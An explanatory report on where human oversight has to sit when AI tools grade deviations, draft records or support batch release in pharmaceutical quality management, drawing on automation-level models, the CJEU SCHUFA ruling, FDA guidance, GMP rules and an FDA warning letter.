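# Decision support and autonomous decisions in AI-supported quality management systems: where human oversight must sit

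## Quality management systems and where AI enters them

A quality management system (QMS) consists of the procedures, records and responsibilities by which a firm ensures that its products meet their requirements. Makers of medicines and medical devices must run one, and regulators inspect it. Testing the finished product is not enough. A sterility test, for example, uses up the vial it examines, so confidence in the other vials must come from how the plant made them. Much of the system now runs on software. *Digitalisation in European pharmaceutical manufacturing* (Fahom et al., 2026) lists the QMS among the core information systems of a medicines plant, along with those that run production, hold laboratory results and store electronic batch records.

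Quality management software stores and routes records, while people judge whether a departure from procedure matters, what caused it, and whether the batch may go to patients. Firms have begun to add AI tools that classify, retrieve, draft and recommend at these points. How much a tool may do before a person has to judge its output depends on which judgement it supports.

### One deviation, from report to batch release

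Suppose a plant fills an injectable medicine into glass vials, and its inspection station rejects 6% of one batch, mostly for hairline cracks. The usual rate is about 1%, and the written procedure allows 3%. Exceeding that limit is a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or specification that the firm must record, assess and, where warranted, investigate. Unusual waste is a common trigger. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* state that a validated, well-controlled process should produce fairly consistent waste from batch to batch, and that the firm may need to find the cause of any excess and assess its effect on the product.

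The line operator or the shift supervisor opens the report. It records what happened, when, on which equipment and in which batch, and what the shift did immediately (stopped the line and set the vials aside). A quality assurance specialist then grades the risk, typically as minor, major or critical. Most of the later steps depend on this grade. A minor deviation may close with a correction and a short note, while a critical one leads to a full investigation and a hold on the batch. A crack can let microbes into a sterile product, so the specialist will not grade this deviation as minor.

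A small team investigates, usually a production engineer and someone from quality, with the glass supplier if the evidence points there. They read the equipment logs, search for the same defect in earlier batches and test possible causes against the evidence, such as a new lot of glass, a hotter sterilising tunnel or a part that maintenance moved. As a legal minimum in the US, the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* (part of the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations) requires the firm to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside the set limits, whether or not the batch has already shipped. The team must also look at other batches and products that may share the fault, and record its conclusions and the follow-up.

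Suppose investigators find that a technician refitted a guide rail too tightly. The firm must now take a corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which removes the cause of a problem or prevents one. Engineering resets the rail and adds a gauge check to the maintenance procedure. Quality approves the plan and later checks whether the cracks have stopped. Quality assurance closes the deviation once the stated cause fits the evidence, the file covers the effect on the product, and the CAPA has an owner and a date. The CAPA can stay open for months afterwards.

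The batch still needs a release decision. In the United States, the quality unit makes that decision. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* empowers the people in this unit to approve or reject materials and finished products, and they review the production records before any product leaves. In the European Union, a named individual called a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch. The quality unit or the QP may release the sound vials, order a second inspection or reject the lot.

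Under govinfo's *§ 211.192 Production record review* (2019), a US batch record must identify who performed and who supervised or checked each significant step. If automated equipment performed a step, the record must identify the person who checked that step. The provision was last amended in 2008, long before language models were proposed for this work.

### Validation and the rules for software

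Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of legal and regulatory standards for making medicines. The US version, CGMP, is in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). The EU version is a guide with numbered annexes.

Both rest heavily on validation, which is documented evidence that a system or process performs as required for its intended use. The intended use is the documented task, inputs, limits and users for which the firm has approved it. For the filling line, engineers run batches under set conditions and show that fill volumes and reject rates stay within limits. For conventional software, testers specify what each function must do, run cases with known right answers and keep the results. That method relies on the software giving the same answer every time. In a 2026 talk on the future of the QP, reported by PharmaSource, Mukesh Patel of CommQP pointed out that some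 AI systems do not, so a single passed test is weaker evidence of how the system will handle the next case. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) has extended its GAMP guidance on validation to cover this. *ISPE AI Summit and AI Guide* (Kantor, 2026) describes additions for governing training data and for checking performance on live data after launch.

Two general sets of rules govern software in a medicines plant, and both apply to AI tools as they do to other software. Annex 11 of the EU GMP guide covers every computerised system that a firm uses in GMP work. The firm must validate the application, control who has access and consider, based on risk, whether to include an audit trail, an automatic record of who changed what and when. Annex 11 is being revised, and GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22* lists stricter demands on system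 specifications, suppliers, audit trails, electronic signatures and security. Regulators published the draft in July 2025, and by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted around 2,900 comments but had yet to review them in detail, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*.

The US counterpart, 21 CFR Part 11, sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures. These include validation, time-stamped audit trails, and signatures that belong to one person and stay attached to one record. A signature on the cracked-vial investigation shows who signed it and when, but not how much of the AI-written narrative that person checked.

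Medical device makers follow a parallel international QMS standard, ISO 13485. It covers the same topics as the rules for medicines but uses some different terms ("nonconformity" where a medicines plant would usually write "deviation"). It also requires firms to validate the software they use in their QMS. The US Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485 by reference, so a firm that sells devices in both the US and Europe now follows largely the same QMS requirements in both markets.

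### The tasks for which firms are offered AI

*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from IFPMA, the international federation of medicines makers, describes AI's general uses as automating repetitive tasks and analysing large datasets. Within a quality management system, AI is offered for a fairly short list of tasks.

| Task | What the tool returns | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|
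| Visual inspection | Accept or reject, for each unit | Trained image classifier |
| Finding similar deviations | A ranked list of past records | Text-similarity model |
| Classifying a new deviation | A proposed risk grade or category | Trained classifier |
| Drafting | A deviation narrative, procedure or CAPA proposal | Generative model |
| Trending complaints and deviations | Groups of related cases, alerts | Clustering and statistics |
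| Batch record review | Missing entries, odd values, mismatches with the approved dossier | Fixed rules, classifiers or generative summaries |

At the inspection station, image models check for particles, cracks and wrong fill volumes. The review *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models are better than older rule-based cameras at both catching defects and passing sound units, but gives no figures for the margin. It also describes tools that group similar deviation reports and suggest corrective actions.

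Retrieval by meaning can find records that a keyword search misses, such as an operator's report that says "fractured" when the search term is "cracked". *Fountain* (2023) describes an assistant for general manufacturing, built into the workflow where engineers propose planned departures from a design. Its developers tuned language models to score how close two engineering texts are in meaning. They linked these models to a graph of the product's parts, its known failure modes and the failures customers had reported, so that the engineer sees a chain of causes behind each suggested risk. A medicines plant deals mostly with unplanned deviations, but the search problem is much the same. The tool returns records that people wrote and that anyone can open.

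Drafting tools take on more of the investigator's work. An ISPE article on training staff for AI would let a tool draft the deviation narrative, suggest root causes, compare a procedure with a regulation and propose a CAPA, but leaves scientific evaluation and approvals to people. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Piyush Modi of the drug maker Amneal on using AI to find trends in minutes or hours, where staff now read hundreds or thousands of pages.

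The most ambitious map of AI uses in quality management covers batch release. On a slide reproduced by PharmaSource, Patel matched an AI use to each of the 21 responsibilities of the Qualified Person (QP) in Annex 16 of the EU GMP guide, from reviewing batch records to finding signals across complaints and recalls. He was addressing a real gap, since a QP certifying a batch today may have no easy way to look at a similar batch from three months ago. The slide shows that someone can name a plausible tool for every duty, but not that the tools work.

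### Classifiers and generative models

The right-hand column of the table does not show the technical difference that matters most for oversight. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, such as thousands of images of vials that inspectors have marked as sound or cracked. Given a new image, it computes a score for each label and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the possible labels are fixed in advance, a validation team can run the model on labelled vials that were not used in training and count the cracked vials it passed and the sound ones it rejected. If the firm freezes the model's parameters, the same image will normally get the same label later.

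A generative model, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chat assistants, composes text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. The same request can therefore produce different wording when repeated. A paragraph on root cause also can't be scored against a fixed list of right answers. The text can include a claim that appears in none of the underlying records, an error called hallucination, and Patel worried that a QP reading an AI summary might have no way of noticing it.

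In the cracked-vial case, if a classifier wrongly proposes "minor", the specialist has only one word to check against the file. If a generated narrative invents a line stoppage at ten past two, the error is harder to spot because it reads like the true sentences around it. Regulators have taken this difference seriously. PharmTech (2026) reports that a draft EU annex on AI, Annex 22, would keep generative models out of critical GMP uses, a position the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reconsidering.

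The two kinds can overlap in a product. If a vendor prompts an LLM to choose one of three risk grades, the possible answers form a closed list, and a team can count the errors.

### How much of this is in use

Published adoption figures for 2025 and 2026 run from 10% to 87%, and much of that spread comes from the question asked. Nearly 87% of the consultancy KPMG's life-sciences respondents reported integrating AI agents (systems that carry out several steps with little or no prompting) into workflows, products and services, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Life sciences firms move from AI pilots to scaled adoption*. That figure covers use anywhere in the company, from research to sales. In Pharma Manufacturing's *Life sciences manufacturers overwhelmingly embrace smart tech*, 53% say they use AI to improve quality, which could mean almost anything on a factory floor. That survey comes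 from Rockwell Automation, which sells automation equipment, and its 143 decision makers included equipment makers and engineering contractors.

Surveys report less AI use in quality work than across pharmaceutical functions generally. The analytics firm GlobalData found that 34% of 157 pharmaceutical professionals had AI in place for a specific function, with drug discovery the leading use, according to Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain*. Sharkov (2026), in *Quality Management Industry Report*, asked 100 life-sciences quality teams about AI in quality work. Of these, 10% were using it, 17% were actively exploring it, and 30% were hesitant because of unanswered questions. Sharkov's employer, ZenQMS, sells QMS software and advises customers to put their QMS in order before adding AI, so a low figure fits its sales message. The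 split by sector (7% in manufacturing, 12% in packaging) is based on too few responses to use, since only ten teams in total reported using AI.

Anderson reports an audience poll from a 2026 online discussion that points the same way. Of the respondents, 16% said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review, 28% were piloting low-risk applications and 28% were exploring. Anderson gives no sample size, and people who attend a session on AI are not a random sample.

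ISPE runs the broadest industry survey, which typically draws around 400 responses, mostly from its own network. In the edition that closed in early 2025, Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues (2025), in *Pharma 4.0*, found that AI and machine learning had the most pilot projects of the 19 technologies but relatively few implementations, even at small scale. Kantor puts the failure rate of AI projects as high as 80% but gives no basis for the estimate. Romero-Obon and colleagues report higher adoption, with 35% of companies piloting or deploying AI to monitor their processes, but this figure comes from secondary reports and combines pilots with live use.

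There is even less evidence on AI in batch release, the decision at the end of the workflow, and it points to very little use. Redmond's informal summary of a regulators' panel at a December 2025 ISPE conference, in *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports that the panellists had not yet inspected any high-risk AI in batch-release decisions. The same panel described fast uptake of generative AI for documents and deviation summaries. When Patel asked companies what they had live in QP-related processes, they repeatedly answered that very little was deployed; visual inspection of sterile products was among the few areas with some uptake. *The Connectivity Crisis Blocking AI Deployment in Pharma Manufacturing*, by MasterControl, a vendor that would benefit from finding otherwise, also reports no organisation where AI systematically drives manufacturing and quality decisions.

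Regulators' records do not fill the gap. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists GMP among the new AI uses that companies raised with the agency in 2025, mostly in early, exploratory meetings, but states that it does not attempt a full count. The results published by Sharkov, Anderson and Canzoneri and colleagues do not separate tools whose every output a person judges from tools whose outputs take effect directly.

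## What separates decision support from an autonomous decision

Decision support is an output that a person weighs before deciding, with the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. An autonomous decision is an output that takes effect without a person's judgement on that case. Both definitions depend on what happens after the software produces its output, so a firm can tell which of the two it has only by following the output through the workflow, not from a vendor's product sheet.

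Suppose a classifier grades a new deviation "minor" with a score of 0.91. At one plant, a quality assurance specialist reads the operator's report, looks at the proposed grade, opens the equipment log and picks a grade, so the model supports the specialist's decision. At another plant, which runs the same model with the same error rate, the quality management software writes "minor" into the record and routes the file to the short closure form, so the model's output is the decision. One installation can do both. If the software records every grade that scores above 0.90 and sends the rest to a specialist, the claim "we only use AI for decision support" is true only of the deviations the specialist grades.

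An output takes effect as soon as it changes something that other people or machines act on, for example by lifting a hold, moving a file to another queue or sending a vial to the reject bin. This can happen well before the final decision on the batch. A signature counts as judgement only if the person signing has read the case.

Human-factors specialists likewise define automation by the task rather than the machine. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. By that definition, a firm that buys a grading tool has not automated anything until it decides which part of the specialist's work the tool will take over.

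### Four functions and ten levels

The best-known scheme for describing that choice is in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. On the vial line, a camera photographs each vial, an image model scores it for cracks, a rule compares the score with a cut-off and selects "reject", and a gate pushes the vial off the line. All four run without a person. A tool that finds similar past deviations automates the first function and some of the second, and leaves selection and action to the investigators.

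Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for decision selection that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. The table applies this scale to deviation grading, and the last column shows where three common terms fall on it.

| Level | What the software does with the grade | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
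| 1 | Nothing; the specialist grades alone | No automation |
| 2 | Lists all the possible grades | Human-in-the-loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Human-in-the-loop |
| 4 | Proposes one | Human-in-the-loop |
| 5 | Records the proposed grade if the specialist approves | Human-in-the-loop |
| 6 | Records it unless the specialist vetoes it within a set time | Human-on-the-loop |
| 7 | Records it, then informs the specialist | Human-on-the-loop |
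| 8 | Records it and informs the specialist only if asked | Full autonomy |
| 9 | Records it and informs the specialist only if its own rules call for that | Full autonomy |
| 10 | Records it and takes no account of the specialist | Full autonomy |

With a human in the loop, a person judges the system's output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, outputs take effect automatically while a person monitors them and can step in. Under full autonomy, nobody is in a position to step in, and people learn of a case only if they look for it. Usage of these terms varies, and *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a conference paper on cooperation between people and machines, reserves "in the loop" for people who are actively engaged, control the system directly and make decisions in real time. A specialist who approves grades from a queue would hardly meet that definition.

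Levels 2 to 5 can be decision support if the specialist really weighs the output. Levels 7 to 10 are autonomous decisions. At level 7 the specialist learns of each grade promptly and may reverse it, which is a useful safeguard, but the decision is still autonomous because the grade stands and other people work from it until it is reversed. How to classify level 6 depends on whether anyone looked at the grade, as discussed in the second hard case below.

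The scale's weakness for a quality department is that it describes how a firm has configured the software, and people may use it quite differently. If specialists approve every proposed grade without reading it, a level 5 system works like a level 7 one. Parasuraman and colleagues partly recognised this problem, stressing that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An investigator who used to write a deviation narrative and now checks one is doing a different job, possibly a harder one. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a later reply to Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The levels are therefore useful for recording what the software may do, but they are poor evidence that a person is exercising judgement.

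### Four hard cases

Suppose a tool ranks open deviations by predicted risk. Forty arrive each day, and the specialists have time to read about twenty-five properly. They work from the top and close the rest after a glance. The tool doesn't grade or close deviations, so its vendor would call it decision support, and that is fair for the top twenty-five. For the bottom fifteen, the low rank determines that nobody will look closely. No person made that judgement about any of those cases, so the ranking works as an autonomous decision for them.

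The specialists may well be unable to read all forty reports, and a sensible ranking may well be better than reading in order of arrival. That is a reason to use the ranking, but the unread cases still haven't been judged by a specialist. The firm could require a minimum reading of every deviation before anyone consults the rank, which would make the tool decision support again but give up some of the time saved. Alternatively, it could have people read a random sample of the low-ranked reports. Sampling would show how often the tool gives a serious deviation a low rank, but the reports outside the sample would still go unjudged.

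With a default grade, which is level 6 on the scale, the software assigns "minor" at intake, and the grade becomes final after 48 hours unless someone objects. The record shows a grade and no objection whether a specialist considered the file and let the grade stand or was on leave and never saw it. The firm can't show afterwards whether a person judged the case, so the arrangement belongs with autonomous decisions. If the file can't move until the specialist selects a grade, the record will show that a person chose it. This still doesn't guarantee that the specialist thought about the grade, particularly if the field is already filled in.

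A reviewer who approves 200 outputs an hour has 18 seconds for each. That may be plenty for an enlarged image of a vial with a possible crack, but it is far too little for a two-page deviation narrative. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, the reviewer would read about 70 words and open none of the logs that the narrative is based on. The approval rate therefore has to be judged against what a competent person would need to do to find an error in that kind of output. If the schedule doesn't leave time for that, the approvals are autonomous decisions, even though a person signs them. They may be worse than openly autonomous decisions, because the signature suggests a check that nobody made, and colleagues at later steps will rely on it.

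The inspection machine seems like an easy case. It cannot release vials, because that decision belongs to the quality unit or the Qualified Person, but it can reject a vial without anyone else judging it. Many people would consider this autonomy harmless, because a wrong rejection loses only the contents of that vial.

But the machine also accepts vials into the batch. The person who later releases the batch judges the lot as a whole from records and counts, and does not check each vial for cracks. Inspectors may check a sample of the accepted vials by hand, but most get no second look. Acceptance is therefore also an autonomous decision and, unlike rejection, it can send a cracked vial to a patient. "It can reject but not release" is true of the batch but misleading about individual vials. In the same run, the machine also provides decision support for the batch release, since a quality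 unit should weigh a result such as a 6% reject rate where 1% is usual.

Calling an output autonomous identifies where assurance has to come from, and is not a criticism of the machine. If nobody judges the individual vial, confidence must depend on how well the firm tested the machine and how closely it monitors the results.

### When a score is already the decision

Courts have faced the same problem in consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores for banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, named in the judgment only as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The company described its method in broad terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions, an answer any vendor of an "advisory" tool might give.

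The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) as a question about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was insufficient. On those facts, the CJEU held that the score played a "determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision, even though a bank made the final one.

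The judges also worried that splitting the process between two organisations could circumvent the applicant's right to an explanation. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to the applicant, because SCHUFA had taken no decision. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

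The ruling has little legal bearing on a medicines plant. Article 22 protects people against decisions about themselves, so it doesn't cover decisions about a batch of vials. (A tool that scored technicians on their record of deviations would be different, because the regulation's definition of profiling includes performance at work.) According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the scoring in that case is prohibited in principle, and the German court had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception. That prohibition doesn't prevent a plant from letting software grade deviations.

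The reasoning carries over much better. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. A quality department can likewise check how its specialists use the output of its own tools. A disclaimer that the output is "advisory only", or a procedure that names the specialist as the decision-maker, would count for little if the specialists follow the output in almost every case.

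A plant has to adjust this test before using it, because reviewers also agree often with an accurate tool. If a classifier grades 1,000 deviations and gets 980 right, a perfect reviewer would change 20 grades and agree with the other 98%, which is still "almost all". If the real reviewers changed only one grade, they agreed 99.9% of the time but corrected at most one of the 20 errors. The firm therefore has to compare the reviewers' changes with the tool's errors, which it can count only if someone grades a sample of deviations without seeing the tool's answers. The CJEU did not need this comparison, because a poor score shut applicants out of credit whether or not it was accurate. In a plant, the reviewer is there to catch mistakes, so the share of the tool's errors that reviewers correct matters far more than the overall rate of agreement.

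### Whether the user can check the basis

US law on clinical software bases the distinction on the tool's design. In 2016 Congress excluded software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation, if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets this criterion. The guidance is final but not binding.

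FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended users, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and any patient groups for whom it is untested or unreliable. The output should also show information specific to the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another condition in the example is that the developer expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to understand those guidelines.

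FDA considers software for a critical, time-sensitive task unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It links this to automation bias, which it defines as people's propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came, and FDA expects it to increase when people must act urgently. There is no fixed cutoff in hours. At a public briefing in March 2026, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours would fail, but that not every warning about the next 24 hours would.

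Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a prioritised list of options for a patient as decision support, but generally not a single directive. However, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This clinical rule is a weaker basis for treating a deviation ranking as decision support than it might seem, because a doctor can see all five treatments on a ranked list, while the specialist with forty ranked deviations never gets to the bottom.

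This guidance doesn't govern a plant's quality management system, since it classifies software for health professionals as devices or non-devices. Its idea of an independent basis is still the most useful part of either legal test. To grade a deviation on that basis, a specialist would need the operator's original report, the clause of the grading procedure that the tool applied, the past records it treated as similar, and a notice of any missing data, such as a blank equipment number. With these, the specialist can reach a grade without relying on the model. If the screen shows only an AI-written summary, the specialist can check whether it is coherent but not whether it is true.

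At the same briefing, FDA confirmed that software built on a language model may qualify under this criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its output. The same test seems right for the plant. A fluent root-cause paragraph with no references fails, while one that links every claim to a log entry might pass if the reviewer has time to open the links.

Two gaps remain when the idea is applied to quality work. First, FDA's time limit targets urgency, but quality staff are more often short of time because of volume. A deviation can usually wait until tomorrow, but the reviewer with 200 approvals an hour can't spend longer on any of them, so FDA's reason (not enough time to consider other information) still applies. Second, the criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a tool could meet it with a thorough explanation panel that no one opens.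 FDA partly anticipates this by asking developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid information overload, and it notes that some may need usability tests. At the briefing, however, its official had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would demonstrate independent review. A plant would need to examine both whether users could check the output, as FDA does, and what they actually do with it, as the Court of Justice does.

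### Authority, information, time and competence

A tool supports decisions only if a person has the authority to overrule it. Firms can weaken that authority without changing anyone's job title. If accepting the tool's grade takes one click, but changing it takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, the workflow pushes people towards acceptance.

The person also needs information from outside the tool, enough time to use it on this kind of output, and the competence to judge what they see. A new specialist may have the authority, the full file and enough time, and still not see why a hairline crack matters in a sterile product. The reviewer should also know where the tool tends to fail. Draft Annex 22 is consistent with this. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, from the GMP training organisation ECA, says that where a model informs an operator's decision, the draft would have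 the firm describe the operator's responsibilities in the intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. The blog article *The Missing Middle in GMP Decision Making* interprets this as requiring more than simple approval, with people who understand the system's limits and can make sense of its outputs. That is one practitioner's reading of a draft, but it is hard to see what else the monitoring would be for.

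Meeting one of these conditions does little to make up for missing another. An extra hour does not help a reviewer who has only the AI summary to read, and 18 seconds is too little time to use the complete log.

A serious objection to this distinction is that no workflow fully meets the conditions for decision support. Long before AI, specialists worked under time pressure, relied on colleagues' reports that they could not verify, and varied in skill. A Qualified Person certifying a batch depends on work by dozens of people. If decision support requires perfect authority, information, time and competence, then it has never existed, every tool in the plant makes autonomous decisions, and the distinction is useless.

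The conditions have to depend on the errors that the reviewer is supposed to catch. A firm can list the likely errors in a given output (a serious deviation graded as minor, an invented line stoppage, a misread equipment number) and ask whether this reviewer, with this file and this much time, could plausibly notice each one and act on it. Firms can test this by slipping known errors into the queue on a normal working day. People can still disagree about how often the reviewer must catch them, but the standard ought to be stricter for a sterile injectable than for a misfiled training record.

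The objection still has some force. Suppose the tool that finds similar deviations fails to return the one earlier record that would have pointed to the overtightened guide rail. The specialist reviews everything on the screen carefully and competently but finds no error, because the information shown is correct. More authority or time to review it would not reveal the missing record. The omission therefore takes effect without anyone's judgement, even though most people would call the workflow decision support. The reviewer cannot guard against such omissions unless they also search by other means, and the firm has to test how often the tool misses relevant records.

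## Decisions that the law reserves for a person

US and EU medicines law assigns some quality decisions to people by role. A firm cannot let software make these decisions, however accurate the software is. Most of the rules are much older than current AI tools, and they specify who must decide more clearly than who must do the analysis behind the decision.

### Approval, certification and release

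In the United States, the quality unit's authority covers more than the finished batch. Under § 211.22 in the current eCFR, the unit approves or rejects components, containers, labelling, in-process materials and drugs made for the firm under contract. It must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. In the cracked-vial case, an AI tool could draft the new gauge check for the maintenance procedure, but the quality unit would have to approve it before technicians followed it.

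*21 CFR Pt. 211* (2011) defines the quality unit as "any person or organizational element" that the firm designates. Because the section does not contain the word "human", a lawyer might make the strained argument that software qualifies. FDA made that reading hard to defend in 2026, when it told the drug maker Purolea that a human from the quality unit must clear what its AI agents produce.

EU law makes an individual, the qualified person (QP), responsible for certifying each batch. *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every manufacturer to have at least one QP permanently and continuously at its disposal. Under Article 51, the QP must ensure that each batch was made and checked in line with the law and with the marketing authorisation, the licence that fixes how the firm makes and tests the product. The QP must then certify this in a register, which the firm keeps available to inspectors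 for at least five years. The European Parliament (2024) has voted at first reading on a proposal to repeal and replace the directive, so the article numbers may change.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU GMP guide on batch release, divides release into checking the batch's manufacture and testing, certifying the batch, and transferring it to saleable stock. Only the certification must come from a Qualified Person (QP). Software could collect the checks and move the stock, but an uncertified batch must stay on site or travel under quarantine, and the firm needs safeguards to keep it out of saleable stock. A system that moved a batch to saleable stock without a QP's certification whenever a model's score was high enough would break this rule.

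Under Annex 16, a Qualified Person (QP) may certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation if the product still meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. The QP should also know about any deviation that could affect compliance. The risk grade therefore carries legal weight. If a classifier wrongly grades a deviation "minor" and the workflow leaves minor deviations out of the QP's file, the QP certifies the batch without knowing about a deviation that Annex 16 expects them to consider.

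Device makers have more freedom than medicines makers to choose who authorises a release, because device rules have no general equivalent of the QP's certificate for each batch. ISO 13485 still requires a firm to approve documents before issuing them, complete the planned checks before releasing a product, and record which person authorised the release. If the firm accepts a product that fails a requirement, it must also record who authorised that. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) adds a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who must ensure that the firm has appropriately checked its devices under its QMS before release.

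### When equipment may replace one of two people

US drug rules require two people for certain production steps, one to do the work and another to check it. Paragraph (c) of eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* lets automated equipment replace the person doing the work, but one person must still check that the equipment "properly performed the operation". This covers weighing and measuring out components, adding them to the batch, calculating yields, cleaning and maintaining major equipment, and other significant steps in the batch record.

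FDA added the paragraph in 2008 to put an existing policy into the regulation. Manufacturers and other commenters asked for much more, and FDA answered them in *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008).

| What commenters proposed | FDA's answer |
|---|---|
| No human check for a validated system with real-time alarms | Refused: a person must verify that the system is operating as planned and watch for abnormalities |
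| Equipment checks a step that a person performed | Refused |
| Equipment both performs a step and checks it | Refused |
| Earlier validation of the software counts as the check | Refused: a person must check how the equipment actually performs |
| No need to redo automatic yield calculations by hand | Accepted: a person may instead verify that the equipment worked properly |

The person checks the equipment and need not check every output. For processes that add components continuously over long periods, FDA did not expect a person to witness each addition. It let firms set how much and how often to check, based on the system and its controls. A dispensing system can therefore make autonomous decisions about individual additions, while a person remains responsible for verifying that the system works.

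FDA's refusal to let equipment check people's work matters more for current AI tools. Software that reviews a completed batch record for missing entries and unusual values checks people's work. A firm may use it as an extra check, but under the 2008 rule it cannot replace the second person on a manual weighing step. FDA also declined to extend the paragraph to the second-person review of laboratory records, or to let a system issue an electronic batch record without a person verifying that it is correct and complete. The quality unit's own approvals are not on the list either.

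FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1982) explains how a firm can meet the duty to identify "persons" in the batch record for steps "performed, supervised or checked by a computerized system". The firm must validate the program, document its checks and record the first step, the last step and any branching steps. It must also show that the computer examines the same conditions a human would and is at least as accurate. FDA disagreed with a commenter who in 2008 took this as permission to automate the checking as well. It said the guide covers only how to identify persons in the record and still relies on people, for example to record the checks. The accuracy test is a sensible minimum for any AI tool that examines a process step, but a person is still needed even if the tool passes.

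Paragraph (b) of § 211.68 applies more broadly than the list in paragraph (c). Firms must check the accuracy of data entering and leaving their computer systems, more or less closely depending on the system's complexity and reliability. A language model that drafts deviation narratives should therefore need much closer checking than a dispensing scale.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's position on AI-written quality documents comes from one passage in its *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter of 2 April 2026 to a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. A warning letter is not a court ruling, but sets out violations that the agency believes it has found and gives the firm 15 working days to respond.

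When FDA inspected the plant in October 2025, the firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records (the templates for individual batch records). The firm had not reviewed these documents to ensure that they were accurate and complied with CGMP, which FDA cited as a violation of § 211.22(c), the paragraph on procedures and specifications.

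The quality unit had also failed in its duties to ensure that the firm established and followed procedures, that someone reviewed batch records before release, and that production and process controls were adequate.

The investigators also found that the firm had distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA described this as overreliance on AI. This failure is harder to fix than leaving a document unread, because a reviewer who did not already know the law could have checked every page the agents wrote, found each one accurate, and still not noticed the missing validation.

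The firm had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for CGMP activities, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA based this requirement on the general CGMP clause of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and on two regulations, § 211.22 and § 211.100. None of these provisions is specific to AI, so FDA evidently does not think it needs a new rule to act against unreviewed AI documents.

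It is uncertain how broadly that sentence applies. If "any output" applied literally to every firm, it would rule out a tool that records deviation grades on its own. That reading would also fit poorly with § 211.68, which lets people check some automated steps at intervals. A narrower reading seems better because the letter addresses one firm and FDA's own examples are procedures and specifications, which the quality unit has to approve individually whoever drafts them. Even so, a plant that runs an AI agent inside its QMS should expect an inspector to quote the sentence.

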